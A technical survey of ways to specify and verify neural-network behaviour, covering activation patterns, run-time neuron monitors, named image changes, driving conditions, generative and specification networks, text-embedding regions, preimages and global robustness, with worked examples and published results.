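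Some inputs clearly follow the MNIST patterns, and Geng and colleagues require a pattern to cover a significant share of its class before it can serve as a specification. A verifier can check whether any input follows a pattern by dropping the output condition and searching for one. But a pattern that only one real image follows would be almost as useless as one that no input follows, so every proof should come with the pattern's coverage, measured on images that were not used to extract it. If the proof applies only inside a ball, it should come with the number of images inside that ball that follow the pattern.

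### Inputs that follow no pattern

At δ = 0.99, 2,161 of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow none of the ten patterns. Geng and colleagues call the region outside all the patterns the unspecified region and offer no guarantees for it. A system that relied on the patterns would have to answer "don't know" for these images, which make up more than a fifth of a test set of ordinary handwritten digits.

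This can be an advantage if the system mostly abstains on images that the network would misclassify or that belong to none of its classes. Research on run-time monitors gives some idea of how well this works. These programs watch the hidden neurons while a network is in use and warn when their behaviour is unfamiliar.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes such a monitor, built from the on/off states of a single layer near the output. For each class, the monitor stores every complete pattern of this layer that occurs on a correctly classified training image. It warns if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than γ neurons. The monitor thus accepts many patterns per class, whereas a class pattern is a single list of requirements.

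The monitor was tested on an MNIST network that misclassifies 1.19% of images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this error rate and the published shares of flagged images.

| Allowed differences γ | Share of all images flagged | Share of misclassified images flagged | Share of correctly classified images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 37% | 1.6% |
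| 2 | 0.60% | 16% | 0.4% |

The monitor catches most errors only at the strictest setting, where about nine in ten warnings are false alarms. At γ = 2, it misses five out of six errors.

Cheng and colleagues also monitored 21 neurons for a single class of traffic sign, the stop sign. At γ = 3, they report that 54.54% of the flagged images were misclassified. The published percentages match a set of 240 images, which would make this six of 11 flagged images. With no differences allowed, the monitor flagged 79 images, eight of them misclassified. The looser setting removed 66 false alarms and missed two of those eight errors, but the numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

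### Monitoring for unknown classes

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor meant to detect inputs from classes absent from the network's training data. The monitor records the values of the neurons in one or more layers, not just whether each neuron is on or off. For each class, it groups the training examples into clusters and stores the smallest and largest value of every neuron in each cluster. The intervals for each cluster form a box. If a new input falls outside all of the predicted class's boxes in any monitored layer, the monitor outputs "do not know".

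Boxes also take less time and memory than a large collection of on/off patterns. For 10,000 MNIST images, the box monitor took two seconds with four layers, while Cheng and colleagues' method took 17 seconds with one. On a layer of 84 neurons, the on/off method ran out of memory while building the monitor. A single class pattern avoids this problem because it is only a list of neurons and states.

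Henzinger and colleagues have published a version of the objection about truth. If an input lies outside the boxes, the network has processed it in a way that did not occur in training. They note that an input inside the boxes may still not belong to the class, because an unknown object can produce familiar neuron values, and they suggest running a different kind of detector alongside the monitor.

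They present detection and false-alarm rates only in charts, but a later study gives numbers for the share of warnings that were correct. In *Into the Unknown*, Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020) first trained each network on about half of a dataset's classes, then showed it images from all of them. A person labelled the flagged images, and the network learned each new class once it had enough examples. The researchers tested the box monitor and another that measures how far an input's neuron values are from the nearest cluster, and compared both with a rule that warns when the network's confidence in its prediction is below 0.9.

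| Images | Distance monitor | Box monitor | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% |

These percentages depend heavily on how common unknown classes are. On MNIST, a monitor that warned at random was correct 48% of the time, because about half of the images belonged to unknown classes at first. If that share had stayed at one half, 81% correct warnings would mean the distance monitor flags unknown images about four times as often as familiar ones. At that ratio, if only 1% of the images belonged to unknown classes, about 4% of the warnings would be correct. The actual ratio is probably higher, because the share of unknown classes fell during the experiment, but most warnings would still be false.

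More recent detectors use more than on/off states. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combines a neuron's output with its influence on the decision, and reports better results than 21 earlier methods on benchmarks based on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that decodes radio signals. It also uses the abbreviation NAP, but for clusters of inputs with similar values throughout a layer. An older clustering method accepted 91.8% of familiar signals and 15.6% of unfamiliar ones. The paper's method accepted almost no unfamiliar signals, but only 79.0% of familiar ones.

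Abstaining on a fifth of familiar inputs is therefore not unusual for this kind of method. A monitor can abstain less often if it tolerates a few violated requirements. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, describes one that counts how many of a class's typical neurons are in the wrong state and warns only above a set number. A proof for the original pattern does not cover the additional inputs that this rule accepts. Allowing one violation of a pattern with 745 requirements would mean proving robustness for 745 coarser patterns, each with one requirement dropped. Allowing two would take 277,140 proofs, one for each pair of dropped requirements, unless the verifier could handle the count of violations directly.

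None of the detection results depend on a proof. A monitor based on a class pattern would issue the same warnings whether or not a verifier had checked the pattern.

### Altered images and the wrong class's pattern

A provably robust pattern for the digit 7 gives no protection when an attacker alters a picture of a 7 until the network predicts 1. The altered picture cannot follow the pattern for 7, because the network predicts 7 for every input that does. But the system checks the pattern for the predicted digit, which is 1.

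If the altered picture violates the pattern for 1, the system abstains and the attack fails. If it follows the pattern, the system accepts the picture as a 1. A proof for the pattern does not prevent this, because it only guarantees that the network predicts 1, which is what the attacker wants.

The VGG-19 evidence leaves this question open because it covers only the pattern of an image's original class. Measuring protection would require counting how many misclassified images followed the pattern of the wrongly predicted class. This can happen even without an attack, as a few MNIST test images follow another digit's pattern.

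An attacker may also know the pattern. Research on detectors of adversarial examples has repeatedly found that detectors that stop ordinary attacks can fail against attackers who know how they work and try to evade them. Lukina and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ibrahim and Nassar, *Hack the Box*, on fooling monitors like the box monitor. There is no obvious reason why activation patterns should be an exception, since the states they require are fixed and an attacker with access to the network can check every requirement while altering an image.

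A different proof could provide real protection. For the digits 7 and 1, it would have to establish that

for every x in R(P_7) and every x′ in R(P_1): ‖x − x′‖∞ > ε.

Suppose that, for every pair of classes, changing each pixel by at most ε could never turn an image that follows one class's pattern into an image that follows the other's. An attacker limited to such changes, starting from an image that follows its own class's pattern, could then make the system abstain but could not make it accept the image as another class. This guarantee would also apply to unseen images. Geng and colleagues proved the special case ε = 0, where the patterns do not overlap, for all pairs of MNIST patterns at δ = 0.99. To prove the property for a larger ε, the verifier would have to analyse two copies of the network at once.

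This kind of protection conflicts with the search for coarser patterns, because larger regions can only bring different classes closer together. A pattern that nearly all real 1s match may also be easier for an altered 7 to match.

### Retraining

A proof about a ball or a pattern applies to one set of weights, so retraining requires a new proof. The ball is still a meaningful specification after retraining, but the pattern may not be, because a neuron can take on a different role. Even two networks that compute the same function have different patterns if their neurons are in a different order.

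One can extract a new pattern by running the new network once on each training example. For a rough comparison, Lukina and colleagues' monitors, which also involve clustering, took about one minute to rebuild after each retraining for MNIST and 41 minutes for CIFAR-10. Retraining the network itself took 26 seconds and about four minutes, respectively. A verified pattern also requires repeating the verifier queries, nine per class for MNIST, and the new proof might fail. Repeating this work is manageable for a network that changes once a year, but not for one that learns continuously.

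### Rounding errors

Even if the weights stay the same, rounding can make the running program differ from the verified network, because a rounded sum can depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly larger number than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together.

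Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's proofs hold for the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, where they hold for the program people run. They built networks that behave normally under some computing conditions and misclassify almost everything under others. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of these networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already found false proofs by two verifiers.

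Marabou, the verifier behind the pattern proofs, was not among the eight verifiers tested. The experiment shows only what a malicious designer can do and does not estimate how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network. Szász and colleagues explain that a practically sound verifier is feasible if the program always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order exactly, but they do not offer one. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* addresses the problem for a different kind of certificate.

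Rounding also affects whether an input follows the pattern, because this depends on the signs of hundreds of neuron values. If one of these values is close to zero, an input may follow the pattern in the running program but not in exact arithmetic, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. A simple remedy is to accept an input only if every required value is on the correct side of zero by more than the largest possible rounding error, though the system would then abstain slightly more often. This works for accidental errors if one can bound them tightly, but a designer who wants to exploit rounding can build a network in which the errors are large.

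### Activation functions other than ReLU

On/off states suit ReLU because the function has two linear pieces. Many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. GELU has no point at which a neuron switches off. It outputs 0.84 at z = 1, −0.16 at z = −1 and −0.004 at z = −3.

One can still call a neuron active if the value entering it is positive. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also allows a neuron's average value as the threshold. These patterns have well-defined regions, but fixing the states no longer makes the network linear, so the verifier still has to approximate every neuron.

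The states can nevertheless make this approximation much tighter. A verifier can bound GELU from above by a straight line between the two ends of the range of z. The largest gap between the line and the curve depends on that range:

| Known range of z | Largest gap above GELU | Largest gap above ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0 |

Requiring z to be positive removes most of the gap for GELU and all of it for ReLU. A finer state, such as "between 0 and 1", reduces the gap for GELU further. Geng and colleagues propose to study three such states in future work: values up to 0, values from 0 to 1, and values above 1. Henzinger and colleagues' boxes already assign an interval to every neuron and work with any activation function. A box's conditions are linear in the neurons' outputs, so a verifier could take them as input in the same way as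 a pattern.

### Convolutional layers and transformers

Each channel of a convolutional layer applies one set of weights at many positions in an image, with a separate neuron for each position. If an object moves to another part of the image, different neurons in the channel become active. Two photographs of the same kind of object may therefore agree on few individual neurons, even if the network detects the same features in both. This may be why Geng and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 pattern at δ = 1.

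Requirements on whole channels would avoid this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that familiar images are more likely than unfamiliar ones to activate a few neurons in a channel strongly, and used this to detect unfamiliar images. A requirement that at least one neuron in a channel exceed some value is difficult for a verifier because each position is a separate case. A requirement on the channel's average would be much easier to add to a query because it is a single linear condition.

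Tuononen and colleagues also ignore position by comparing how values are distributed within each channel. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with many convolutional layers, the clustering settings recommended in earlier work left most images outside any cluster. In the radio network, they found no distinct groups, and neuron values changed gradually with the signal-to-noise ratio. They clustered inputs without using class labels, so this is not direct evidence against class patterns, but it suggests that a network's internal states need not fall into a few clearly separated types.

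Proofs are also harder for transformers because attention layers multiply values that all depend on the input, so the network remains non-linear even when every on/off state is fixed. Wan and colleagues report that their detector also works on transformers, but detection does not require a proof. Geng and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

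## Other ways to describe a region of inputs

Activation patterns remove the limit on distance, but a person cannot read a list of 745 neuron states, and the list applies to only one network. Several other proposals replace or extend the ball and avoid one or both of these problems.

### Named changes to an image

An engineer can define a region by a familiar change, such as a shift in brightness, and a range of strengths for it. For brightness, the region around an image x0 consists of the images

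x0 + t·(1, 1, …, 1), with t between a lower and an upper limit.

Every pixel changes by the same amount, so t is the only free variable. A verifier can add a layer in front of the network to compute the image from t, and then treat t as the input.

Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. The verifier can divide the range of angles into short intervals and enclose the rotated images for each interval in a box. The proof then also covers images in the box that are not rotations, and narrower intervals reduce this excess.

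In the two-neuron network, brightening (0.5, 0.45) by t gives (0.5 + t, 0.45 + t). Neuron a always outputs 0.05, so s = 0.25 − ReLU(2t − 0.05), which is positive for every t below 0.15. Darkening the image by up to 0.45, where x2 reaches zero, therefore doesn't change the prediction. That distance is three times the radius of the largest robust ball, but the proof covers only points on one line.

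The verifier NNV3 represents many such regions in a common form called a star set. According to Tumlin and colleagues, a star set contains the inputs

c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm,

where c is a reference input, v1 to vm are the permitted directions of change, and the numbers α1 to αm satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Brightness needs one direction, while an L-infinity ball needs one for every pixel. The same tool checks malware detectors against changes that leave a malicious program working, such as harmless bytes added to its file.

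The main weakness of defining a region by a named change, such as rotation, is that the proof covers only that change. A rotated picture of a 1 is still the same person's 1, so these regions are no better than balls at covering other people's handwriting.

### Driving conditions

Fog and darkness have no simple formula. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, define them using pairs of images from the driving simulator CARLA. Each pair shows the road from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. The region is the set of blends

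x_clear + t·(x_condition − x_clear), with t from 0 to 1.

They considered a ball unsuitable because one large enough to contain the night image would also contain images that no camera could produce.

They trained two steering networks for a simulated highway and two for an arterial road, one of each pair on clear images only and the other on images from all four conditions. The verifier used CROWN's linear bounds and divided the range of t into 16 intervals at each camera position. It then bounded the average steering change along the route. The limit on this average was about 0.84 degrees. A steering error of that size would use up the car's 0.67 metres of room on either side if it lasted 1.85 seconds.

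Excluding clear images, where there is nothing to prove, the study had 12 combinations of network, road and condition. The verifier certified five, and the car stayed in its lane in simulated drives of all five, though in one it deviated by the full 0.67 metres allowed. The verifier did not certify the other seven, and the car left its lane in five of these. In the other two, the verifier had found a way to vary the condition's strength from one camera position to the next that took the car past the limit, whereas each simulated drive used one strength throughout.

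The study also found that checking only the full-strength condition can miss a problem. For one network on the arterial road, the average steering change in low sun was 0.37 times the limit at full strength but 1.87 times at t = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues use the second result to explain why the car left its lane on every attempt, but those drives were at full strength, where the average change was within the limit. Their explanation is therefore incomplete, and the average may miss errors that matter on the road.

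A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also differ from a real image of light fog. Ghalan and colleagues found that a realistic appearance is not enough, because a formula for fog reproduced the simulator's images fairly well but the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. The proofs also apply only to the recorded camera positions, 133 of them on the arterial road.

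The largest of the four verified steering networks had 101,888 ReLUs, far more than the networks in the activation-pattern proofs. The region for each image had only one free number, so the verifier could divide it into short intervals and did not need to split on individual neurons.

### Regions produced by a generative model

A generative model can learn a change from examples instead of blending two images. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use a network G that takes an image x0 and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of the image. Training on original and changed images teaches G what the numbers should do. The region is

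{G(x0, μ(x0) + z·σ(x0)) : ‖z‖ ≤ r},

where μ and σ are networks that set a typical change for x0 and its spread. This is a ball in the space of z, and G turns it into a curved set of images.

The verifier joins G to the classifier and treats z as the input. This is difficult because image generators often end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that cannot be split into linear pieces. Wu and colleagues first enclose the sigmoid between straight lines. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the real network does not produce, they add tighter bounds around that point and try again. For one pair of MNIST networks, this raised the average provable radius r from 0.139 to 0.157.

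They applied the method to 100 correctly classified images for each type of change, with 20 minutes per image. The table shows the number of proofs for some of these changes. Shear slants an image sideways.

| Images | Change | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
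| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The amount of visible change at a given r depends on the generator and the image, so r = 0.2 may be a slight change in brightness but a large rotation. The rows are therefore not evidence that the networks tolerate brightness better than rotation.

Proofs can reveal differences between training methods with similar test accuracy. Wu and colleagues compared two methods that gave almost the same accuracy on sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%. At r = 0.1, the verifier proved robustness for 37.0% of the selected images with the first method and 73.8% with the second. A third method, which accounted for the expected change during training, reached 86.6%.

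The generator is also the main weakness. If it has learned fog badly, a proof about its images provides little evidence about real fog. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, under favourable conditions, a real changed image is likely to lie close to an image the generator can produce. The proof applies to that real image only if the region also includes a small ball around each generated image. They recommend that people inspect the generated images and counterexamples, which can show whether the generator or the classifier is at fault.

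The developers of Marabou later turned the approach into a competition benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes the benchmark's networks as an MNIST classifier joined to a generator of sheared digits.

### Conditions evaluated by a second network

A second network can also recognise inputs instead of producing them. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call it a specification network. Their example is a driving network f that must slow the car when a stop sign appears. Since nobody can list all the pixel combinations that show a stop sign, they propose training a separate network g to detect one. The specification is then

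for every image x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

There is no reference image, so a proof would cover every image in which g detects a stop sign, including unseen ones. The verifier receives both networks with a shared input and searches for an image in which g detects a stop sign but f does not slow the car. Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tested it on MNIST and traffic-sign networks.

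For the two-neuron network, suppose g outputs "yes" when x1 − x2 is above 0.4. Every such input has x2 below 0.6, and the verifier can prove that the first network predicts A for all of them. If g instead outputs "yes" above 0.3, the input (1, 0.65) is a counterexample, since its margin is 0.35 − 0.65 + 0.2 = −0.1. The verifier cannot determine whether the first network should predict A there or g should output "no".

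This is a serious problem for images because g can have adversarial examples too. A verifier that searches all possible images may find one that looks like noise but for which g outputs "yes". The proof would then fail even if the driving network is right not to slow down. Xie and colleagues suggest using another specification network to exclude unrealistic inputs, but that network may also have adversarial examples.

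An activation pattern has the same form as this specification if we treat the test "does x follow the pattern?" as g, but this g consists of neurons from f itself. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share errors. This reduces the circularity that comes from taking a pattern from the network under test.

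### Regions of similar meaning in text

Text needs a different approach because words cannot change by a small amount the way pixel values can. Language programs usually turn a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. A box drawn around the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings is an ordinary region of numerical inputs, so a verifier can try to prove that a classifier gives the same answer throughout it.

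In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio and colleagues study such regions, which they call semantic subspaces. They focus mainly on the embedding gap, the mismatch between a geometric region and the meanings it is supposed to represent. Most points in the region correspond to no sentence, and the region may contain sentences with a meaning other than the intended one.

Very few of the points can be sentences. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 3.5 × 10^89 sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense. A box in 384 dimensions, a common size for sentence embeddings, has about 3.9 × 10^115 corners. Even if every sequence landed on a different corner, fewer than one corner in 10^26 would correspond to a sequence.

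A proof covers every sentence whose embedding lies in the region, but the verifier must also rule out counterexamples at points that are not the embedding of any sentence. A small region is easier to verify but may contain no sentences except those used to draw it. Casadio and colleagues therefore measure how well a verified region generalises, using a program that generates new versions of the sentences in it. This serves the same purpose as measuring an activation pattern's coverage on test images. It does not solve the problem that two sentences differing only by the word "not" can have similar embeddings but need different answers.

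### Preimage approximation

The methods so far start with a set of inputs and try to prove something about the output. Preimage approximation starts with an output condition Ψ and approximates its preimage, which is the set of all inputs in a chosen domain for which the network's output meets Ψ. For the condition "the network predicts A", the preimage is the whole region of the domain that the network classifies as A.

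Computing a preimage exactly is rarely practical, so researchers approximate it from inside or outside. An inner approximation contains only inputs that are proven to meet the output condition. An outer approximation contains every input that meets the condition, and possibly some that don't.

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska build inner approximations from linear relaxation, an approach they extended in a framework called PREMAP. Over the whole unit square, CROWN's bound for the two-neuron network, with a lower line of slope 1 for neuron a, is

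s ≥ 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.2.

Wherever the right-hand side is positive, the network must predict A. This condition describes a simple region with one straight boundary, which covers 30% of the square. To cover more, the method splits the problem and repeats the calculation in each part:

| Splits | Inner approximation of class A | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.2 > 0 | 30% |
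| On b | b inactive, or b active and x2 < 0.6 | 68% |
| On b, then on a | All of class A | 76% |

When the method splits on neurons, its result closely resembles a set of activation patterns. Each piece is a pattern region, sometimes with an extra linear condition, and the largest piece here is the region "b inactive". The method can instead split the range of an input, which gives pieces defined without reference to neurons.

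The two approaches differ in how they choose the pieces. The counting algorithm for class patterns looks for neuron states that real examples share, and a verifier then has to check the result. A preimage method needs no examples and produces only proven pieces, but most of its computation may go to combinations of pixel values that look like noise. Like the pattern "c active", an exact preimage only restates the network's predictions.

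Preimages are more useful when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning, such as position and speed. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) study networks that repeatedly control a moving system. They work backwards from a goal or an unsafe state to the states that lead there. They distinguish states that must reach the target from states that may reach it, because disturbances can affect the motion. To prove that the system reaches its goal, they use an inner approximation of the states that must reach it. To prove safety, they use an outer approximation of the states that may become unsafe, and check that it contains no starting state.

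The main weakness is scale, because a useful approximation in high dimensions may need an enormous number of pieces. Akinwande and colleagues describe propagating sets backwards through a neural network as a known difficulty, and they say that earlier methods for systems with nonlinear dynamics scale poorly.

### Global robustness

Global robustness keeps the distance ε but requires predictions to be stable around every input in a large domain, not just around one reference input. No network that predicts more than one class on a connected domain can satisfy the simplest form of this requirement, because two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Practical definitions therefore make an exception near boundaries or limit how much the scores may change.

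Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use the network's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the class scores. Their asymmetric definition requires that

for all x and x′ in the domain with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε: if the confidence at x is above τ, the network predicts the same class at x and x′.

The symmetric definition is weaker and applies only when the confidence is above τ at both inputs. It suits a system that passes uncertain cases to a person.

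In the two-neuron network, confidence exceeds 0.6 when the margin s is above 0.405 or below −0.405. Moving each input by at most ε changes s by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.2, s changes by at most 0.4, so it cannot fall from above 0.405 to zero, and the asymmetric property holds over the whole unit square. The symmetric property holds even for ε = 0.4. However, confidence exceeds 0.6 on only about 30% of the square, and neither property applies to two nearby inputs that both lie outside that region.

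With a proof of asymmetric global robustness, the user doesn't have to run the verifier again for each new input. If the confidence is above τ, the prediction is stable within ε.

The verifier has to consider two inputs at once, so it analyses two copies of the network. Bounding each copy separately gives a poor estimate of how far apart their outputs can be, so Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, also tracks the difference between corresponding neurons from layer to layer. An earlier tool for confidence-based robustness handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. The table lists some of TwoSafe's proofs of the asymmetric property.

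| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Confidence τ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | under 3 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 112 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 3 minutes |
| Human activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 seconds |

The activity-recognition proof covers the full range of all 561 inputs, from −1 to 1. The network's designers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. At the same ε but with τ = 0.9, TwoSafe could not settle the asymmetric property, though it proved the symmetric one in about 11 seconds. At τ = 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric property. The aircraft proofs cover only part of the aircraft network's input space.

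In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead require that a chosen output score differ by no more than a set amount between any two inputs in the domain that are within ε of each other. Their tool, SABRE, uses branch and bound, splitting on whether the difference between two copies of a neuron is positive or negative. A fast relaxation solved 115 of their 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204.

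Their largest network, an MNIST classifier, has 9,518 neurons, but for images the domain is itself a small ball around one example, with a radius of at most 12/256. The two inputs being compared may differ by at most 3/256. These proofs depend on a reference input, which global robustness was meant to remove, so they cover unseen images no better than ordinary balls do.

The main weakness of global robustness, even over a large domain, is that it guarantees only that similar inputs receive similar treatment, not which inputs belong to a class. TwoSafe's experiments also permitted only small changes, at most 0.01 on inputs that mostly range over one or two units.

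### How the proposals compare

Network size is only a rough guide to how hard a proof is. Proofs are possible for much larger networks when a region has one free number per image than when every pixel can vary.

| Region | Defined independently of the network under test? | Can a person read it? | Does it reach unseen data? | Size of networks verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named change or driving condition | Yes | Yes | Only changed versions of the reference images | Up to 101,888 ReLUs |
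| Generative model | Yes | Only by looking at samples | Only generated versions of the reference image | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers smaller than ResNet |
| Specification network | Yes, if trained separately | Its purpose, but not its exact boundary | Yes, where the second network recognises the input | MNIST and traffic-sign classifiers |
| Region in text embeddings | Yes, if the text encoder is separate | Only through example sentences | Rewordings whose embeddings lie inside | Classifiers that take embeddings as input |
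| Preimage | No | Yes, if it has few pieces and meaningful inputs | Yes | Mainly small control networks |
| Global robustness | Partly, since confidence comes from the network | Yes | Yes, but it guarantees only stability | 500 ReLUs on a full input range, 9,518 neurons within small balls |
| Activation pattern | No | No | Yes, if the input follows the pattern | 1,024 ReLUs without a ball, 2,568 within balls |
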